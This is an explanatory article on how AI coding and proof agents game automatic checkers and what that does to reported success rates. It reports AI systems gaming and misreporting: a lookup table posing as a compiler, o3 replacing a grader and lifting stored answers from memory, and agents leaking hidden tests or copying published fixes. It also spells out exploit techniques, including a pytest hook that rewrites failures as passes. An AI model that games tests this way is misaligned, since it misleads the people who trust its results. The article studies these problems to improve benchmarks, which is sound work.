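# Reward hacking of automatic checkers for code and proofs, and its effect on measured success and cost

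## How automatic checkers grade code and proofs

AI systems now write more software and formal proofs than anyone can read, and automatic checkers do much of the grading. A checker is any automatic procedure, such as a test suite or proof verifier, that accepts or rejects a submitted program or proof. The success rate that a developer reports is usually the share of tasks on which the checker accepts a submission. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when a system gets a submission accepted without doing the task or by a method the task does not permit.

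*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a suite of visible tests that the agent could run as it worked. One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compiled the test programs with GCC, the compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted hashes its input, looks up the matching entry and emits code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the tests that the researchers had withheld. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the withheld ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, selected the table because it ranks candidates by their score on the visible tests.

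Visible tests are those an agent can see and run while working, and held-out tests are used only for grading. In SpecBench, the held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. They add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites.

### From issue text to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format that much of the testing of coding agents follows. It draws its tasks from GitHub, where users of software projects file issues (bug reports or feature requests) and developers respond with pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They split each one into a solution and a set of tests, then ran the tests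 without the solution and with it. Tests that failed without the solution but passed with it went on a fail-to-pass list, and tests that passed both times went on a pass-to-pass list. After discarding cases that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, they had 2,294 tasks.

For example, one task is to repair a bug in sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. It appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. A user had reported that the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed because the function used a variable before giving it a value. The agent, a language model with tools (typically a terminal and a file editor), receives that report and the sympy repository as it stood before the repair. In current practice, the repository sits in a container, an isolated environment with its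 own copy of the files and dependencies. Software called the harness gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and calls the checker. The agent reads the code, tries commands and edits the function. Its messages, commands, outputs and edits make up the trajectory. Only the patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed, goes forward for grading.

The agent cannot see the deciding test, which asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. In the original SWE-bench procedure, the harness restores the repository to its starting commit, installs the project, adds the held-out tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test script. A parser then extracts the test names and outcomes from the log. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passed. A test missing from the parsed results counts as a failure, as does a patch that will not apply even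 after an automatic attempt to fix its formatting.

In SWE-bench, where codebases average 438,000 lines, roughly 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check that the issue is fixed. The other 40% have two or more, and a few very long lists raise the mean to 9.1. Each task also has pass-to-pass tests, with a median of 51, which check that the project's existing behaviour still works.

The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how later benchmarks extended the format to other languages and longer jobs. Recent benchmarks still use the two lists, including *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The earlier SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the tests in the container the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there, including files outside its patch, could affect the result. The new harness copies the patch into a fresh container and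 grades it there. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of their tasks, while Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task sets differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but when scores are near 99%, even a few wrong grades can change the ranking of the leading systems.

### From statement to kernel check

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, statements are types and proofs are terms of those types. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example that a proof of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1", just as a real number ρ has the type "real number". To check a proof, the computer only has to check that the term has the claimed type.

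The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* shows how to prove `p ∧ q ∧ p` ("p and q and p") from a proof `hp` of the proposition `p` and a proof `hq` of the proposition `q`. Humans and machines usually write such proofs with tactics, which are commands that transform whatever remains to be proved. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two smaller goals, `p` and `q ∧ p`. The tactic `exact hp` closes the goal `p` by supplying its proof. Splitting `q ∧ p` in the same way and supplying `hq` and `hp` completes the proof.

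Lean does not take the tactics' success as the verdict. Running them produces a proof term, which for this theorem is

`fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩`

and this term goes to the proof kernel, the small core program that checks every step of a finished proof. The kernel can work from the inside out. `hq` has type `q` and `hp` has type `p`, so the inner pair has type `q ∧ p`. Pairing `hp` with it gives `p ∧ q ∧ p`, which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts. Had a faulty tactic put `hq` in the first position, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the term.

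Under this arrangement, tactics can be long, badly written or chosen by a neural network, and, according to the Lean reference manual, bugs in them do not threaten the soundness of the whole. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, calls the principle the de Bruijn criterion: the part that needs trust is kept small and separate from the complex machinery around it. In Lean, several hard jobs are done outside the kernel by the elaborator, which translates what a user writes into the core language. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* also mentions independent re-implementations of the kernel in other languages, which can be used to check one another. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one written in Lean itself, which can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original.

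A checker's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its acceptance of a submission to be reliable. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) lists the trusted base of a Lean judge used in computer-assisted algebra: the kernel, the official definition of the goal, and the axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof) that the judge permits. The programs that searched for the proofs are not part of the trusted base. They may fail to find a proof or submit a file that the judge rejects, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

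A software benchmark has a larger trusted base than Lean, consisting of the tests, the installation, the test runner and the parser that reads the log. These parts do fail. Dan and colleagues found a parser that dropped failures and credited tests to the wrong file, which affected 47 tasks. Lean's advantage shrinks somewhat when an AI system wrote the proof and nobody has reviewed it, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code during the build. For such submissions, the Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays the exported term through the kernel outside that sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the examiner wrote down.

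### What acceptance establishes

Tests check a program on a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input that its statement mentions. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives this as the main reason for wanting proofs about software. The `kernS` test above checks one expression, so a patch that recognised that exact string and returned the expected answer would pass even if it left the fault in place for every other input. Adding tests enlarges the sample but still leaves some inputs unchecked. Zhao and colleagues note that their own held-out suites are also finite and cannot certify that a program fully meets its specification.

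Neither kind of checker can check whether its standard expresses what somebody wanted. If a specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be ordered, a function that always returns the empty list meets it, and the proof that it does is valid. The Lean developers therefore separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and they list human error in the statement among the risks that remain even after comparator has run. Getting a statement right can take a long time. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result of the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

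Dan and colleagues call a task valid when its tests pass every solution that does what the instruction asks and fail every other solution. A checker can fall short of this by rejecting a correct solution or by accepting an incorrect one.

| | The submission does the task | The submission does not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | Correct accept | False accept |
| The checker rejects | False reject | Correct reject |

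A task from the software project flipt, in SWE-Bench Pro, could produce false accepts. The task was to add a cache, which stores values and returns them later, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. OpenAI gives a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, as an example of a false reject. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether he was missing something. An agent that made the option work would have failed, because the held-out test required the function to issue a deprecation warning in an exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read.

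False rejects have attracted attention for longer than false accepts. When OpenAI had developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, the reviewers scored each task on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They did not score whether the tests were easy to game, and could only note this in a free comment field. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, a deliberately cautious figure because the most severe of three opinions decided each score. The `kernS` test rightly received the best possible mark, since no correct repair would fail it, but that mark does not measure how many incorrect repairs would pass.

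False accepts are harder to catch than false rejects, partly because developers who want a better score inspect the failures but have no such motive to inspect the successes. Routine validation doesn't help much either. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 of their tasks. This is a sensible minimum, but most wrong submissions fall somewhere between an empty patch and a correct solution.

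A false accept can also result from either deliberate gaming or poor design, and the checker's result is the same in both cases. The visible tests accepted Codex's lookup table, which was a deliberate exploit. On another SpecBench task, a database, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query. Its program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the pieces could not work together. Zhao and colleagues count that as an ordinary design failure, not deliberate gaming.

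### The same checker in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses checkers to train the systems they grade. The model attempts a task many times, the checker scores each attempt (in the simplest case, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection), and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The method is appealing largely because nobody has to label the attempts by hand. Tan used it to train open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The reward from the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had in part learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions, so the 58.1% was not a reliable measure of skill. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns GitHub issues into both training and test tasks. In one trial, it built 269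 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average of $0.045 each. A weak test from such a pipeline can reward a submission that does not do the task during training and count the same kind of submission as a success during evaluation.

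## What counts as gaming a checker

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from research on reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start with two reward functions: a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which training actually raises. A policy, written π, is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect to collect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

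J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change that raises it would make the result worse. Suppose a household robot should clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward, but its designer rewards it only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. The two programs that Codex wrote for SpecBench's compiler task fit this pattern if the held-out tests stand in for the true reward. The lookup table scored higher than the real compiler on the visible tests but lower on the held-out ones.

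The definition applies to a checker, not to a particular run. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a system may follow any randomised policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every test suite is therefore hackable, including those nobody has gamed.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too restrictive. They add a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour, which rules out proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For a coding model, the base policy could be the model before training on tests. Suppose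 that model solved 40 tasks out of 100, and after training it solves 50 and passes another 20 by gaming the tests. Its true reward has risen, so this definition does not count the result as reward hacking, even though its test score of 70 overstates the number of tasks it solved.

### Definitions that label a single run

METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, defines cheating in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates that the model completes tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating runs count as failures, and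 tasks of more than 270 hours half the time if they count as successes.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as a false accept, meaning any incorrect response that a verifier accepts, however it came about. This suits a theory of training, because an honest mistake and a deliberate exploit earn the same reward. As a definition of gaming, it is both too broad and too narrow, since it includes honest mistakes and leaves out correct answers copied from a forbidden source.

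The broadest category is the unearned pass, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a pass that does not reflect the capability the task was meant to test. Some unearned passes are violations. Calling one a violation requires evidence that the agent had a way to get around the evaluation, that it knowingly chose to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that doing so had a bearing on the grade. Others are failures of the checker. In one run, an agent wrote seven working tests as requested but put them in a new file, and it received credit even though the grading criteria required an existing file.

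How gaming is defined can change the apparent trend between models. GPT-5.1 Codex passed 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Luo and colleagues found violations in 2 of them and other unearned passes in 29. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations and 2 other unearned passes. The newer model therefore had about 35 times as many violations, but only a little over twice as many unearned passes in total. Luo and colleagues did not match the two models' settings, so neither ratio isolates a difference between the models themselves.

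The table applies the three run-level definitions, as written, to four cases.

| Case | Hack (Moya and colleagues) | Cheating (METR) | Unearned pass (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table poses as a compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a violation |
| A database passes simple tests, but its parts do not work together | Yes | No | Yes, but not a violation |
| An agent copies a correct fix from a source the task forbids | No | Yes | Yes, and a violation |
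| A model recalls a correct fix from its training data | No | No | Possibly |

### Mistakes, memory and overfitting

An accepted submission is a gamed pass if the agent used a method the task does not permit, or if acceptance depended on something useful only against that checker. One way to apply the second condition is to imagine replacing the checker's tests with new ones written from the same specification. The entries in Codex's lookup table would become useless, while the SpecBench database's code for simple queries would still work. The database was therefore a false accept but not a gamed pass.

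Recalling a published fix from training data is not gaming, because the patch works and the agent did nothing forbidden during the run. The score still overstates how well the model would handle a new bug. Luo and colleagues treat unexpected knowledge as a warning sign, but not as sufficient evidence of a violation. If the agent had instead found the fix by searching the repository's history, the trajectory would show the search.

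Overfitting to visible tests is harder to classify. An agent that reads a failing test and fixes the fault is doing ordinary programming, even if many rounds of this produce a program that fits the visible tests better than any others. A fix becomes gaming when it handles only the test's own values. On one task, GPT-5.5 had to write a C program whose output matched a reference image with a similarity of at least 0.99. The output had reached 0.988, so GPT-5.5 compared the two images and added a correction for particular pixels in one row, which raised the score to 0.994. Luo and colleagues called this unearned but not a violation. The correction would be useless for any other image, but the task concerned only this one, and the output did get closer to it. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whether the task was to reproduce a picture or to write a proper renderer.

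### Shortcuts that no rule forbids

Many benchmark tasks come from public projects, so their solutions are often online. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 had to write tests for a project, but instead fetched the project's own test file from GitHub and submitted an exact copy. They class this as a violation because they consider the use unauthorised, even though the agent had working web access. They also cite an audit by the AI code editor company Cursor, which put the rate of looking up the published solution at 57% across 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8.

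Looking up the official repair is good work if the user wants a bug fixed, but it is almost no evidence that a model can fix new bugs. METR's definition doesn't clearly settle whether such lookups count as gaming, because an open internet connection is not a bug, and a strategy that the instructions never mention is not plainly disallowed. Benchmark designers can settle the question by stating a rule or blocking access. Where they have done neither, the fairest course is to report lookups separately.

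Other shortcuts are easier to judge. One task asked for a program to play Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's source code and found that the simulator seeded its random numbers from the contents of the competing programs. The model then added a number to its program that had no effect on play, tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the best results. The program played no better than before, and a different seed would have erased the gain, so this was gaming whether or not a rule forbade it.

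### From gap to gaming in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues measure a "reward hacking gap", the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, so they don't have to label each run. SpecBench's tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference program of 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. The tasks have 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 held-out tests in total. The researchers made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several other models.

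Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was between 43 and 48 points under each of three search strategies. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues report that code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21).

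They infer gaming from a gap on the premise that a program that meets the specification should have none. This premise seems sound, since each task's reference program passes both suites. However, the visible tests do not always indicate what the held-out tests check. In the compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers.

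A program with a gap therefore does not meet the specification, and its visible score overstates its quality. This is SpecBench's most useful result. But a program with a small gap or none can still have serious problems. Some programs in the compiler task had a gap of zero even though they did not work at all. A program copied whole from a forbidden source could also pass both suites and show no gap.

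An overstated score is weak evidence of gaming, because a programmer who lacks the skill to make features work together will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues reply that stronger models are better at inferring the intended design and rely less on brittle code for single features. They add that even the strongest models keep a gap because the visible tests still reward such code. This is plausible, but the strongest models are also imperfect programmers, so lack of skill would leave them with a gap too.

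Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could combine the features there once the visible tests checked for it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that combining the features was difficult.

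They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against its developers' test suite, which contained only valid programs, but a simpler explanation is that nobody had tested the compiler on invalid ones. The researchers also inspected a range of generated programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of how much gaming occurred.

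### Planted shortcuts in BAITBENCH

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* themselves, so they knew in advance what exploiting one would look like. Agents had to predict a value from a table with 50 numerical features. An agent could edit its program, check its score on a public test set and try again as often as time allowed. The researchers withheld a second test set in which the shortcut did not work.

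In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise,

where β·x depends on the features and b is an offset specific to the entity. The features contain no information about b. However, each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set, so averaging the four training values gives a good estimate of its offset. The held-out set contains only new entities, for which there is nothing to average. In another task, the training data contain near-copies of the public test rows. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so the honest answer is that there is nothing to learn.

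The researchers tested seven agents in 1,258 runs and had two language models judge each run. The judges labeled the final solution reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

On the entity and near-copy tasks, an agent could take the shortcut without breaking the basic instructions. These prohibited using the public test labels except through the scoring program, but they did not prohibit averaging by entity or copying from similar training rows. The stated goal was simply to get the lowest error. The instructions' sample experiment log includes the entry "try target mean by group", discarded after a poor score. Averaging by user would be good statistics if the program were meant to predict for the same users next month. It counts as gaming only if the aim is to predict for new users, an aim the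 basic instructions did not mention.

Half of the runs included a warning that gains from leakage, duplication or entity overlap would not count and that the agent must not keep such a solution. With the warning, the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, which dropped from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, but this could be due to chance. Agents that took these shortcuts after the warning had been told not to, so the 54.0% is better evidence of gaming than the overall 57.1%. In a smaller trial, Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment. Among runs that logged any experiments, the rate was almost the same without the request (55.6%) as with it (56.3%).

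### Whether gaming requires intent

The BAITBENCH judges were told to count a solution as reward hacking even if the agent had reached the wrong target through ordinary optimisation, without intending to cheat. Luo and colleagues require intent for a violation because the remedy depends on it. If an agent knowingly exploited the evaluation, the maintainers need to close the route it used, whereas they need a better test if an honest mistake passed.

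Intent is hard to use as a criterion because the evidence for it comes largely from what the agent writes. Prasad and colleagues had another model read the agents' prose in the 681 runs that both judges had called reward hacking. The agent questioned the validity of its method in 113 of them (16.6%). In 291 (42.7%), it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method in 34.7% of its flagged runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%. A measure that required the agent to question its method would miss nearly all of DeepSeek's flagged runs and penalise Sonnet for being candid, even though both had submitted solutions that relied on the shortcuts.

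The warning also changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Among matched pairs of runs that the judges flagged both with and without the warning, agents questioned their method in 9.7% of runs without it and 26.5% with it. A developer could therefore lower an intent-based rate by training a model to write less about its doubts, without changing its solutions.

For measurement, it is enough to know why the checker accepted the submission. A pass rate is meant to measure how many tasks a system completed by permitted means, so a pass gained with a lookup table makes it wrong whatever the agent intended. The code and trajectory usually show which files the agent opened and what the acceptance depended on. People still disagree about some cases, and asking about intent adds to the disagreement. Two researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 passes. They agreed on 34 when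 deciding only whether the pass was earned, but on 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes.

The gap alone is not enough to assign blame or predict behaviour. An agent that could have written a working compiler but chose a lookup table may have the same gap as one that could not write a compiler at all. More skill would probably help the second agent, but it might only make the first better at gaming. Researchers can tell the two apart by running the task again under different conditions, for example with the rule stated or the shortcut removed. GPT-5.4's response to the warning suggests that many of its shortcuts came from a loose reading of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 73.9% to 65.0%, so misunderstanding explains much less of its behaviour. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so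 a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

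## How software tests are gamed

A passing test suite is good evidence that a program works only if the tests represent the task and remain as written, the reported result is real, and the agent had no access to the answer. Each common way of gaming software tests breaks at least one of these assumptions, and the remedy depends on which one. For example, better tests expose hard-coded answers but not copied fixes, because the copied code works.

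### Tests that do not represent the task

Suppose an agent must write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the visible tests cover 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function with hard-coded answers that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for every other year passes all four tests but fails for 2028. Codex did the same thing on a larger scale when it submitted a lookup table in place of a compiler.

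Special cases are harder to notice. Suppose the agent instead counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function gives the wrong answer for 1900, so the agent adds a line that returns false for 1900 alone. The function now passes every test and is right about most years, but it is still wrong about 1800 and 2100. A reviewer could easily miss the extra line because the rest of the function is sensible.

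An agent can use blanket exceptions to pass tests that check for errors. Suppose a date parser must raise a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for a bad value, when it receives a malformed date. An agent could wrap an unfinished parser so that any failure, including a crash in the parser's own code, raises a `ValueError`. Every test that supplies a malformed date then passes, although the parser may never have examined the date. A valid date in a format the parser doesn't handle produces the same error, and only a test with such a date would reveal the fault.

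*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit of submissions that had already passed their benchmarks. One submission was for a task in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written from scratch. The task involved saving compressed snapshots of a program's state, but the official test compared only the length of the compressed data with a baseline. When the data was too long, the submitted code cut it to one byte less than the baseline, which passed the test but left a file that no program could decompress. A test that decompressed the snapshot would have caught this.

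The same audit also found submissions that passed but were wrong by oversight. In another DeepSWE task, an agent had to let users assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. Its code overwrote the list while still reading from it, so reversing the list 1, 2, 3 by assigning it to itself would give 1, 2, 1. The official tests always took the new values from a separate list, so they never triggered the fault. The submission was a false accept but not a gamed pass, because nothing in its code served only to pass the tests. Yao and colleagues have their auditing agent look specifically for signs of gaming, such as hard-coded expected values, special treatment of tested inputs and code that behaves differently when it detects a test environment.

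### Changes to the tests

An agent that can edit the tests can make faulty code pass without finding a gap in them. Suppose a shop's discount function should return 90 but returns 91. The agent can change the expected value in the test to 91, or mark the test to be skipped. It can also edit the fixture (the prepared data that the test starts from) to remove the order that triggers the fault.

Snapshot tests are especially easy to weaken this way. They compare a program's output with a stored copy of earlier output, and most tools offer a command that replaces the stored copy with the program's current output. Developers run this command after changing the output on purpose. If an agent runs it after introducing a fault, the test compares the faulty output with a copy of itself and passes.

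Editing tests is not always gaming, because a change in a program's intended behaviour often requires a change in its tests, and adding tests is normal practice. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) classifies a run on Django, a web framework, as test tampering because the agent created a new test file after noting an instruction not to modify the tests. The agent wanted the file to reproduce the bug. Creating it may have broken the instruction, but it did not weaken any existing test.

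When a benchmark grades with held-out tests, the harness replaces the agent's test files with the official ones, so editing an expected value does not affect the grade. This defence is unavailable when the only tests are in the agent's workspace.

### False results from unaltered tests

A test usually runs in the same process as the code it tests, so that code can interfere with the result. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) study three ways of doing this against pytest, a widely used Python test runner.

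One way to game software tests is to exit early. When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number called its exit status, and zero conventionally means success. Suppose a grader runs a file of ten assertions and records a pass if the exit status is zero. A submission will pass if it ends the whole process with status zero as soon as the first test calls it, before any assertion has run.

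A submission can also return an object that defines its own equality so that every comparison is true, so a test that compares it with the expected value passes whatever that value is. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 returned a stand-in for a tensor (an array of numbers). The stand-in had the right shape and data type but compared as equal to any other tensor, which let o3 skip the compute-intensive calculation.

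The third method is to alter the test report. Pytest lets a project customise a test run through hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points. A submission can include a hook that changes each failure to a pass before pytest prints the results.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues built a strict evaluator that does not use pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function, converts the returned value to text and compares it with the expected text. An early exit fails because it returns no value. The object that equals everything no longer helps, because the evaluator compares text and never uses the object's own definition of equality. The reporting hook has no effect because nothing loads it.

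However, the strict evaluator cannot detect hard-coded answers, because they are the correct values for the tested inputs. Hu and colleagues trained several small models against the weaker pytest grader. Some of their Qwen models also passed the strict evaluator on some tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to hard-coded test cases. Securing the test report therefore does not solve the problem of unrepresentative tests.

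A submission can also replace the grader. In another of METR's cases, o3 had to write a program that would solve programming-contest problems in Rust. It replaced the function that evaluates Rust programs with one that always reported success. The replacement failed at first because the scoring script required an asynchronous function, so o3 rewrote it as one. A minimal Rust program was then enough for a perfect score on every problem.

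### The trust boundary in SWE-bench

In computer security, a trust boundary separates the parts of a system whose output is safe to rely on from the parts an outsider can influence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, use SWE-bench as an example of a grader that reads its result from the untrusted side. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for such weaknesses, and it found exploitable ones in all ten benchmarks they audited.

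SWE-bench applies the agent's patch inside a container, runs the tests in the same container and grades the patch from the test log. To protect the tests, the harness restores every file that appears in the project's official test patch, which undoes any changes the agent made to expected values in those files.

But a patch can also add files, and the harness does not remove those that are not on its list. Pytest automatically loads any `conftest.py` in a project's top directory, a file that normally holds shared fixtures and settings. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line `conftest.py` that installs a reporting hook like the one described above.

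Consider a task from a project that uses pytest, and an agent that submits only this file and leaves the bug alone. Grading proceeds as follows:

1. The harness applies the patch, which places the new file in the project's top directory.
2. It restores the official test files. They were never altered, so this changes nothing.
3. Pytest starts and loads the new file along with the tests.
4. The test for the bug runs against the faulty code and fails.
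5. The hook changes the recorded outcome from failed to passed, and pytest writes this to the log.
6. The parser finds a pass for every test on the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists, and the task counts as solved.

The tests in this example are unmodified and correctly detect the fault. Restoring them doesn't help because the grade depends on the log, and code from the patch runs in the process that writes it. Wang and colleagues report that the file passes almost all SWE-bench tasks.

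Deleting any `conftest.py` that the patch adds would stop the nine-line version, but other files in the patch could still interfere with pytest. A patch has to be able to change the project's source code, and the tests import that code into the same Python process, so a modified module could tamper with pytest when the tests import it. Grading in a fresh container, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does, discards anything the agent altered outside its patch, but does not by itself remove a file that the patch adds.

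Tests are harder to game when one process runs the submitted code and another judges its output, as in the strict evaluator of Hu and colleagues. Their tasks are contest problems, where a program receives an input and returns an answer. This separation is more difficult for repository tests because they often inspect a program's internal objects directly.

FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 long software tasks, has a similar weakness at a later stage of grading. Its verifier writes the final score to a file, which the harness then reads. The agent works in the same sandbox before the verifier runs and can write to that location. It can leave a file there with a winning score, and if the test script stops early, the harness reads the agent's file as though the verifier had written it.

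Wang and colleagues built these exploits to test the benchmarks. The exploits show that a high score on the affected versions could be false, but not that any particular model used them to get its score.

### Answers within the agent's reach

The container sometimes includes the developers' repair. Git, the system that records a project's changes, keeps the full history alongside the current files. If the harness resets the files to the version before the repair but leaves the repair's commit in the history, a single search command will display the repaired lines.

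IQuest-Coder-V1 is the best-known example. Its developers claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues, citing a public report on the model's GitHub page, attribute about a quarter of its correct answers to reading the commit history and copying the official patches.

The fix may also be on the web. *The Verification Horizon* describes a run on Cloudflare's plugin for Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure. The agent identified the pull request that had fixed the bug, number 2388, and requested its changed lines from GitHub. In a milder case, an agent searched GitHub for the title of the original pull request. Such a search may find only a discussion of the problem, but it can also lead to the fix.

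Held-out tests can leak too. A grader that runs submitted code next to its hidden tests may let that code read them. If the agent can submit more than once, even a pass-or-fail result can reveal what they contain. For example, a trial submission could read the expected answer and deliberately fail whenever it is odd. The agent would then know whether the answer was odd or even, and could learn the rest through further submissions. METR (2026) found exploits with the same purpose in GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions.

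In one of METR's 2025 cases, o3 was asked to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring program calculated the correct result before it called o3's code, so that it could check the code's output. o3's code searched back through the functions that were running, found the stored result in memory and returned it. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to time it properly.

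A copied fix may be entirely correct, so a grader that checks only the final patch cannot detect the copying. Preventing it requires removing later commits and restricting network access before the run starts.

### How these behaviours relate to passing

The Qwen Team used an automated review to measure how often such behaviours occur and whether they are associated with success. The review covered trajectories in which Qwen-Turbo attempted software tasks from its training data. For each behaviour, the table gives the share of trajectories that showed it, the share of those trajectories that passed the tests, and the phi correlation between the behaviour and passing. Phi measures the association between two yes-or-no variables on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Across all trajectories, 59.99% passed. The second column lists the assumption each behaviour puts at risk; the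 team's classification does not include these assumptions.

| Behaviour | Assumption at risk | Frequency | Passed | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | Tests represent the task | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | Tests are untouched | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |
| Changing the test configuration or environment | Reported result is real | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
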